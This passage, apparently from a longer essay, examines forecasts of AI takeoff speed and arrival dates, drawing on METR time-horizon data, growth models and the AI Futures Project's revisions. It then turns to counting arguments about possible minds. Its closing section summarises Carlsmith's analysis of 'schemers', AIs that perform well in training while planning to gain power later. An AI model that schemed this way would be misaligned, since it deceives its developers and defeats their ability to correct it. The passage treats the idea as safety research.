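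All three delays lie between a week and a century. If every takeoff must include at least one new training run of three months, none can take less than a week. Spreading probability evenly over powers of ten from three months to a thousand years would then give a 72 per cent chance that takeoff lasts between a week and a century, so a single fact about how companies build AI would make the supposedly narrow target the most likely outcome.

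However, Davidson and colleagues expect the delays to shrink as AI speeds up the technology, and some improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model, already take much less than three months. Factories can produce the first chips of a new design within weeks, although matching the existing stock of chips might take a year. Yudkowsky's hardware argument also needs no new factories, because the AI in it takes over existing computers. The structural reply is therefore weaker against a takeoff that needs only a few changes to a running model than against one that needs many new generations of models.

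### Distributions over a growth model

In recent work on takeoff, forecasters usually model how AI progress speeds up further progress, put wide distributions on the model's parameters, and calculate how fast takeoff would be. They seldom put a probability distribution directly on its duration.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, did this for the software loop alone, with the supply of chips held constant. Their model starts when AI can do all the work of AI research. It has three main inputs: how much that speeds up progress at first, how quickly further research yields improvements, and how far software can improve. They ran the model many times with different values for these inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation). They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would squeeze more than three years of AI progress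 into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would squeeze in more than ten.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends largely on how much research improves software. Davidson and Houlden estimated that each doubling of the thinking that goes into research produces 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress slows down if this number is below 1. If it is above 1, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last, because the improved AI adds more than enough research to make up for the problems getting harder.

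The probability that the figure is above 1 again depends on the scale used. If the figure lies between 0.4 and 3.6, an even spread over its logarithm gives 58 per cent, an even spread over the figure itself gives 81 per cent, and an even spread over its inverse, the amount of research needed for each doubling of quality, gives 32.5 per cent. These differences are large, but much smaller than when the whole duration is unknown, because data on past software progress have already narrowed the range.

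The estimate of software's limits is based on much less evidence. Davidson and Houlden got it by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, then having others review the answers. Davidson later agreed with critics that the range could reasonably be much wider, which in this model would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

Even so, most of these forecasts describe a takeoff lasting months or years. They fall within Yudkowsky's narrow band because the model starts with the current pace of AI research, which is measured in years, and multiplies it.

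### Exponents and generation times

Growth models of this sort often use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the AI's ability, k sets the pace, and r says how strongly ability feeds back into further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than that, and at r = 1/2 ability rises with the square of time. If r is greater than 1, the curve reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Economists describe exactly 1 as a knife edge, since r would be very unlikely to land on it by chance. This looks like a rigorous version of Yudkowsky's keyhole, with AI either fizzling or exploding.

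But the knife edge concerns the shape of the curve and the antiprediction concerns its length. If A starts at 1 and r is above 1, the singularity arrives after

1 / (k(r − 1))

years. With r at 1.2, that is fifty years if k is 0.1, five years if k is 1, and six days if k is 300. All three curves explode, and two of them do it between a week and a century. Growth with r below 1 needn't be slow either if k is large enough. Ruling out the knife edge therefore doesn't rule out a takeoff on a human timescale.

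The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) questions the equation itself in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He points out that it lets ability feed back instantly, whereas real AI improves in steps. People or AIs have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

Let Tₙ be the time the nth trip takes and ΔAₙ the ability it adds. Ord proves that ability reaches infinity at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

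- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a limited time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … has no finite total, so that ability keeps rising past every level.

If each trip takes half as long as the one before, the total time is finite. If the nth trip takes 1/n years, the total grows without limit, and there is no singularity however much each trip adds. So the length of the trips matters more than Ord's predecessors had assumed. A small fixed gain per trip is enough for a singularity if the trips shorten quickly, but even huge gains can't produce one if the trips stop getting shorter.

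Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and take two years to double their speed. The faster researchers need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on, until their speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. After four years the researchers have completed six doublings and are 64 times as fast. A year later they have completed 18 and are about 260,000 times as fast. The one-month minimum prevents the singularity, but the speedup in the fifth year is still abrupt.

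Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around it, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would soon stop yielding improvements. Better training methods take months to produce gains, and replacing the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential once generation times stop shrinking, and then level off. He warns that this shouldn't be reassuring, because even without an explosion, AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

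The week-to-century argument depends on the generation time multiplied by the number of generations needed. Ten generations of three months each take two and a half years. To fit ten into a week, each would have to take under 17 hours, including any training and testing. Some people may think an AI far better than any human researcher could manage this, and others that training will always need months of computing. This is a disagreement about engineering, and the width of the band on a logarithmic scale is not evidence for either side.

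### What METR's time horizons test

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how fast AI is improving. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for 27 hours, and it isn't a forecast of how long takeoff will last.

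In early 2025, METR estimated that the best horizon was about an hour and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

These figures test the part of the 2008 claim about how AI approaches human ability. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might go from below human level to far above it in less than a week. On METR's tasks, models have instead spent years progressing from work that takes people minutes to work that takes hours, and then days. He had listed this smooth path as possible but unlikely, and by his own account it counts somewhat against his analysis.

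They do not test how fast progress would be once AI does nearly all the research. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion only when an AI could work on the theory of AI as well as human researchers, and METR's results suggest that public models could not yet do this in November 2026. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did much better at work that a computer can check, such as code.

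Some evidence on the feedback loop comes from inside Anthropic. METR found that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's work on research probably caused most of the increase (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

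Tom Davidson, who co-authored both Forethought models, took the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence of an explosion afterwards. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that a doubled pace disproves the strongest claims about computing power, according to which extra research labour would achieve almost nothing without more chips. A shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later. He expects full automation to make progress two or three times faster, even if progress never accelerates after that.

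The trend in horizons is also hard to extend, partly because the scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the time taken is a poor guide to difficulty. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time can therefore hide a change in how fast AI is improving.

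The doubling time seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less secure, because a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3.

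Work inside AI companies may be harder for AI than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons, estimated from other benchmark scores, with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. For tasks that the AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio to OpenAI's figure stayed at 33 and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's figure would lag the estimates by about 18 months but grow at the same rate. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which is a more serious problem for anyone extrapolating the benchmark.

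Ord adds that a model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, but might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas. An infinite horizon therefore wouldn't prove that takeoff had happened. He also shows that a rising growth rate isn't a sign of an approaching singularity. Monthly growth could rise from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and continue in that pattern forever without reaching one.

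He would like AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. Published benchmark scores cannot replace those figures, because a model's horizon can double every few months whether its successor takes a day or a year to build.

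## AI timelines: many routes and wide distributions

Forecasts of when someone will build an AI that can start a takeoff run from 2027 to beyond 2100. Some forecasters reach their dates by listing routes to advanced AI, and others by multiplying the probabilities of the steps required to build it. A third group thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a range narrower than several decades.

### Several routes to advanced AI

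Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describe several ways research might lead to advanced AI. Programmers might write or train software that thinks as well as people do, which is the aim of machine learning. Engineers might scan a human brain in enough detail to run a copy of it on a computer (whole brain emulation). Or biologists might raise human intelligence, for example by selecting embryos, and the smarter researchers might then build the AI. Bostrom concludes that having many paths should make us more confident of eventually reaching advanced AI, because if one path is blocked, progress can continue on the others.

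These routes are only partly independent. Emulation adds the most to the argument, because it could work even if nobody ever understands intelligence well enough to program it. Copying a brain requires only an understanding of its parts. Enhanced researchers add less, since they would still have to program the AI or emulate a brain. They make those two routes faster or more likely to succeed, so giving them a separate probability counts some of the same futures twice. Every route also depends on continued funding for science, and a nuclear war could block them all.

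The existence of many possible routes to advanced AI is stronger evidence that it will arrive eventually than that it will arrive by a particular date. Suppose machine learning has a 30 per cent chance of producing advanced AI within 20 years and a 70 per cent chance of ever doing so. Two slower routes each have a 1 per cent chance of succeeding within 20 years, but their chances of ever succeeding are 60 and 40 per cent. If all three are independent, including the slower routes raises the chance that advanced AI ever arrives from 70 to 93 per cent, but raises the chance that it arrives within 20 years only from 30 to 31 per cent.

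The alternatives to machine learning are slow. Bostrom did not expect emulation within fifteen years, because nobody had yet developed the technologies it would need, and an embryo takes at least two decades to become a researcher. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought it a mistake to be 90 per cent confident either that AI would arrive within the century or that it wouldn't.

By 2026 machine learning was so far ahead that the other routes hardly affected the expected date, but a similar argument applies within machine learning. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, wrote that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he wrote that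 all four had kept working so far. If one stalled, the other three might keep progress going, although all four depend on the supply of computing power.

### Ten steps to 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached their very low estimate by multiplying probabilities. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10 and 45 per cent. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must be in large-scale use by 2043. A superhuman AI that cost more than human workers wouldn't count, and neither would a cheap one with gaps in its abilities.

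| What must happen by 2043, given the earlier steps | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
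| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The authors expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy and responded in advance. They had kept the steps general, so that "invent the algorithms" covers any algorithms that work. Their one firm assumption about technology was that AGI would run on ordinary transistors made in very expensive factories. They also said they had properly conditioned each step on the earlier ones. For example, they expected that when AGI was close, chip factories would be built much faster than they are today, but the risk of war would also be higher because countries without AGI would feel threatened.

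The cost step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations a second. They thought it 80 per cent likely that AGI would need an amount of computing within four orders of magnitude of that. They also estimated that computers were five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains, and that better hardware would make up at most two of those within 15 years. To meet the cost condition, AGI would therefore have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computing. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of that is about 17 per cent, which is close to their estimate for this step.

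The probability of this step depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain. Lowering the brain's figure by five powers of ten, with the rest of the calculation unchanged, raises the step's probability from 17 to 74 per cent. The probability of all ten steps together would still be under 2 per cent.

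An AGI that needs little computing power is both cheaper to run and easier to supply with chips, so success on cost makes success on chip production more likely. A forecaster who ignored this would count the same uncertainty twice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe their 46 per cent estimate for chip production as conditional. Even if that figure needed correcting, raising it to 80 per cent would bring the total only to 0.7 per cent.

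The derailments have a similar problem with timing. A war that delays AGI by five years keeps it from arriving by 2043 only if AGI would otherwise have come after 2038. Someone who expects the technical steps to succeed early should therefore give less weight to wars and depressions. But removing all five derailments raises the overall probability only to 1.1 per cent, so most of the pessimism comes from the technical steps.

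Some of those steps look much easier now than they did in 2023. The 60 per cent for algorithms seems too low, given that public models can already do some work that takes skilled people more than a day. The learning step may be unnecessary. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo says the two most plausible remaining obstacles are AI's need for huge amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job. But he isn't sure that AI has to overcome either before it can automate AI research, since a company might compensate by pooling what all its deployed copies learn.

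There is also indirect evidence on what an hour of AGI's work would cost. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of two older forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both forecasts assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual rate was 200 per cent. A thousandfold gain takes 26 years at the first rate and a little over six at the second. The evidence is indirect because such gains mostly affect the cost of training a model to a given standard.

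Better software does not by itself produce cheap robots or prevent a war over Taiwan. If someone now treats the algorithm, learning and cost steps as certain and keeps the other seven probabilities, the overall probability is 10 per cent. The demanding definition therefore explains much of the low estimate. An AI that does only mental work needs no robots, and it can exist for years before there are enough chips for it to do most of the world's work.

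### What the calendar alone implies

In 2021, before his work on takeoff, Davidson calculated how likely AGI would be if one knew little more than how long people had been trying to build it. His "Report on Semi-informative Priors" treats each year of research as a trial that might produce AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is

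P = 1 / (1/f + n)

where f is the chance one would have given to the very first year. Each failure lowers the estimate a little.

If f is 1/2, this becomes Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But the same rule would have given a 91 per cent chance of AGI within ten years of the field's founding in 1956, which is absurd. Davidson chose f from comparable cases, such as how often researchers achieve ambitious technological goals and how long mathematical conjectures stay open. With his central value of 1/300 and 64 years without success, the chance of AGI was one in 364 for 2021 and 4 per cent for the whole period to 2036.

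Davidson also measured trials by the amount of research or computing instead of by years. Both were growing fast, so the period to 2036 contained many more trials, which raised the chance of success. His overall central estimate was 8 per cent by 2036 and about 20 per cent by 2100, though plausible assumptions gave anything from 1 to 18 per cent for 2036. The definition of a trial affects the result much as the choice of scale affects an antiprediction.

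Davidson offered these figures as a starting point and deliberately left out how capable AI already was and how quickly it was improving. Forecasters today argue mostly about those two things. The report is now mainly of historical interest, as an unusually careful attempt to work out a prior before looking at the evidence.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that people who have looked at the evidence should respond to lasting disagreement among experts by spreading their probability across a wide range of years. His forecast concerns transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

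The disagreement is large. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI equivalent to a country full of geniuses could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord argues that anyone who adopts a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that some equally well-informed person sees the matter more clearly, even though, between two equally well-informed people, the other person does so half the time.

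Ord adds that individual experts are often much less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early. In the distribution Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suspects a policymaker who understood this would conclude that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive, and Ord thinks that is a fairly good summary. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years away.

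People may disagree because they are answering different questions or haven't thought much about them, not necessarily because the evidence is weak. In a 2023 survey cited by the AI Futures Project, AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task but 2116 for the automation of every occupation, although the first would seem to make the second possible. A gap of 69 years between two similar questions suggests that many of the answers were not carefully considered. That weakens the argument for spreading one's probability to match the survey, but not the argument based on the views of people like Erdil, who have studied the subject closely.

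The history of such forecasts is a better reason for humility. Ord notes that over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020. By the end of 2022 it was 2027, and by January 2026 it was back to the end of 2030.

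Ord concludes from the width of the distribution that governments should prepare for AI to arrive soon, when they are least ready, and that people should also keep up projects that take years to produce results. He thinks a book needs about five years to have much effect. A one in five chance of transformative AI within that time reduces the expected value of writing one by only about a fifth. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for AI.

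One can accept Ord's distribution and still think that most people should work on the early scenarios. If there is a 20 per cent chance that AI arrives within five years, work aimed at that case is the better choice if it would do more than four times as much good in that case as other work would do if AI arrives later. That could easily be true if few people are prepared for an early arrival. Ord partly agrees, since he expects AI safety to be more neglected now than later and says that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But he thinks that specialists in AI risk already lean heavily towards the early scenarios, and that it is mostly other people who neglect them.

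### How evidence narrows a wide distribution

Even a very wide distribution can narrow quickly with good evidence. If a forecaster thinks advanced AI is between 1 and 100 years away and uses a log-uniform distribution, the chance that it arrives within five years is ln 5/ln 100, or 35 per cent.

Now suppose researchers report that AI has taken over much of the work at a leading AI company. The forecaster thinks there was a 60 per cent chance of seeing such a report by now if advanced AI is less than five years away, and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. In 1,000 imaginary cases, advanced AI is less than five years away in 350, and the report appears in 210 of those. It also appears in 130 of the other 650. Advanced AI is therefore less than five years away in 210 of the 340 cases with a report, so the forecaster's probability rises from 35 to 62 per cent.

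The size of the change depends only on the ratio of 60 to 20, which means the report is three times as likely if AI is close as if it is not. It is quicker to multiply the odds by three, from 35:65 to 105:65. A second report of the same strength would raise the probability to 83 per cent, but only if it were independent of the first. Two surveys of the same enthusiastic engineers would not be independent, so they should count for little more than one.

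The choice of scale still matters after the update. With an even spread over years, the chance of AI within five years starts at 4 per cent, and the same report raises it only to 11. Reaching 62 per cent from there would take evidence 38 times as likely if AI is close as if it is not. Five years without advanced AI would also be evidence, and would leave the first forecaster with a 23 per cent chance that it arrives in the following five.

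### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published a scenario called "AI 2027" in April 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since. The revisions mostly concern three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
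- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table gives the median dates for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
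| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | A new model in which AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks AI can do |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on engineers' productivity and company revenue |

In December 2025 the group's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than its old model had. Most of the change came from correcting the old model, which assumed that software improvements never get harder to find and had a bug that exaggerated how much AI was helping with research. Many newspapers made the delay look larger than it was by comparing 2027, the year the group had previously considered most likely, with its new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario came out, and Lifland's was 2031.

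Progress then turned out faster than the group expected. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

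For the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simple calculation based on how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated this factor at 2. He thought the excess over 1 was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The starting factor is very uncertain. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower limit, gives spring 2030, and starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, gives autumn 2027.

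Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that methods based on time horizons, productivity and revenue gave him nearly the same date. As a fourth method, he compared events with the original scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had measured progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75 per cent, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for the first three himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

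The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. The forecasters all now expect that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI arriving before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

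### Weighing the November forecast

When a result is very unlikely under a model, the world may be moving faster than expected, the model may be wrong, or the measurement may be bad. Lifland and colleagues explored the first possibility by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But this date relies on a small, extreme subset of simulations from a model that had just predicted badly, and they could not say with any confidence what had gone wrong with it. They also extended several recent trends in simpler ways and got dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Most of those trends reflect the same recent acceleration at Anthropic, so they are not independent.

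In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that Anthropic has sped up but doubts that AI caused most of the speedup. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule this out as a cause. Doubling the growth of that computing power could make progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

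Tadepalli also distrusts the staff polls in which Anthropic's researchers reported working up to 12 times as fast. Even a factor of 7 would imply that the company would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40 per cent of their colleagues to keep using the latest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a factor of only about 1.3. The comparison isn't exact, because the two companies may use AI differently and OpenAI's researchers would still have had the older model, but it makes the larger figures hard to believe.

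His other main objection is that the evidence is about automating AI research. That would be a big step towards an AI that matches top experts in every field, but such an AI may also need data from medicine, law or business that AI research can't supply. METR's report doesn't address this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is closer to the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little under 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than this, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

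Ord's distribution gives a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by about March 2029. To raise that to 50 per cent, he would need evidence nine times as likely if transformative AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. METR's findings, which came after he wrote, surely favour an early arrival. But a ratio of nine seems too high, because the estimate is so uncertain and comes from one company, and the causes of the speedup are still in dispute. A ratio of three would raise Ord's probability to 25 per cent.

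The AI Futures Project's figures also support part of Ord's argument. In August, Kokotajlo's 80 per cent range for the Automated Coder covered a little over three years, from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, although the two had worked on the same model for years. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60 per cent. Three months later, evidence of faster progress surprised all three.

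Since August, the group has also deliberately left one large uncertainty out of its forecasts by assuming that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no intentional slowdown. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, gave regulation a 30 per cent chance of derailing progress. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments did so, AI could arrive years after 2027 even if the technical forecast was right.

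## Counting possible minds and goals

Yudkowsky also used antipredictions to predict what minds will be like, whenever they arrive. The outcome space then consists of possible minds, and it has no obvious scale like the years or powers of ten used to measure durations.

### Aliens without a sense of humour

In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky offers "They won't look like humans" as an antiprediction about aliens, because human bodies take up a tiny part of the range of possible bodies. Aliens on television, by contrast, tend to have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. Yudkowsky adds that aliens won't have a sense of humour. He says he is only predicting that their minds will fall outside the small region of possible minds that includes humour, but people hear an oddly specific claim, as though he had taken an ordinary mind and removed one feature.

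The claim about bodies is safer than the one about humour, because a single difference in limbs, posture, fingers or eyes is enough to make an alien look non-human. If each of those four features had an independent 50 per cent chance of matching ours, all four would match about 6 per cent of the time. Humour is a single feature, so its probability depends entirely on how often evolution produces it.

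Carl Shulman argued in the comments that useful traits will be common among minds, and that humans probably have a good share of the common ones. For example, rhyme helps any creature remember a poem if hearing one word brings similar-sounding words to mind, so it may not be just a human quirk.

We know of only one intelligent species, but we can learn a lot from it about others. Suppose that 1 trait in 100 is so useful that 90 per cent of intelligent species evolve it, and that each of the other 99 is a quirk found in only 1 per cent of them. A trait picked at random then has about a 2 per cent chance of appearing in a given species. But if humans have the trait, the chance that the next species has it too is 43 per cent, because nearly half of the traits humans have are the useful kind. These numbers are made up, but they show how a trait could be rare among possible minds and still fairly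 common among the minds that evolve.

Another reader replied to Shulman that the problems humour solves almost certainly have many other solutions, and that a mind that didn't live in groups would have no use for humour. These points make humour seem less likely, but the reader was still reasoning from what evolution favours, as Shulman had. A third reader doubted that a list of attributes such as "humorous" and "humourless" shows what is possible, since some combinations may be impossible to build out of atoms.

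### From possible minds to probable ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies similar thinking to AI, holding that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2008 by imagining all the minds that a trillion bits could specify. Each of these 2 to the power of a trillion minds is a chance for a claim about all of them to be false, or for a claim that at least one has some property to be true. This is a good reason to think that a brilliant AI with terrible goals is possible, but it doesn't tell us how likely anyone is to build one.

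In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares this style of argument to a creationist one. Creationists count the possible proteins, point out that only a tiny fraction of them work (one in 10^77 is a popular figure), and conclude that evolution could never have found the working ones. But natural selection keeps small improvements and builds on them, and working proteins resemble one another. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other. Gyges argues that AI developers also start from existing systems and a great deal of human writing, rather than drawing minds at random.

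Gyges believes that the case for near-certain catastrophe has always rested on this mistake. Some of the passages Gyges quotes do seem to contain it, including the claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. But the comparison with proteins is limited, because natural selection tests whether a protein works, which is what we want to explain, while training tests how an AI behaves, and an AI could behave well for many different reasons.

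### Carlsmith's argument about schemers

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out a counting argument that starts from that problem. A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, is an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Today's AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the parameters in many small steps, each meant to improve the network's performance on training examples.

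A schemer has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the current training episode, and expect that scoring well now will help it later. Suppose that developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins. Several kinds of AI could score well:

| Kind of AI | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins in this episode |
| Misgeneralized AI | Something that nearly always goes with getting the coins |
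| Reward seeker | A high reward in this episode |
| Schemer | Paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, over all time |

Carlsmith's argument then has four steps:

1. AIs that aren't schemers need fairly specific goals to score well.
2. Schemers can have a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue them.
3. In this sense, there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers.
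4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith is aware that counting can go badly wrong. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but people build cars all the time. He tries to avoid this mistake by counting only the AIs that training would reward.

Carlsmith still has doubts about the last step. It is easiest to justify if SGD is equally likely to produce any of the high-scoring AIs, and he calls this version the strict counting argument. But SGD might be more likely to produce one class of AI than another. He compares this to guessing what Bob ate when he went out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 91 per cent if every restaurant is equally likely, but 33 per cent if every cuisine is. If Bob loves Mexican food, both figures may be far too high.

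Carlsmith also points out that training can overcome enormous odds. Suppose there are 2^100 (about 10^30) schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal, and that each step of SGD can halve the number of candidates. A hundred steps would then be enough to cancel the schemers' advantage, and the largest training runs may have more than a million. However, the steps help only if they eliminate schemers faster than other AIs. If both kinds behave identically on every training example, and nothing else about SGD favours either, a million steps will leave the ratio unchanged. Carlsmith hopes that scheming makes an AI perform worse, because an AI that is always checking whether to rebel has less computing left for its task.

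Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. Many different goals could lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think that training won't produce a schemer. The number of goals still matters here. An AI might play along in training because it wants its developers to get a pay rise, but Carlsmith doesn't take that possibility seriously because only one peculiar goal leads to it. In Bob's case, a forecaster who can't decide between counting restaurants and counting cuisines might average the two figures and say 62 per cent.

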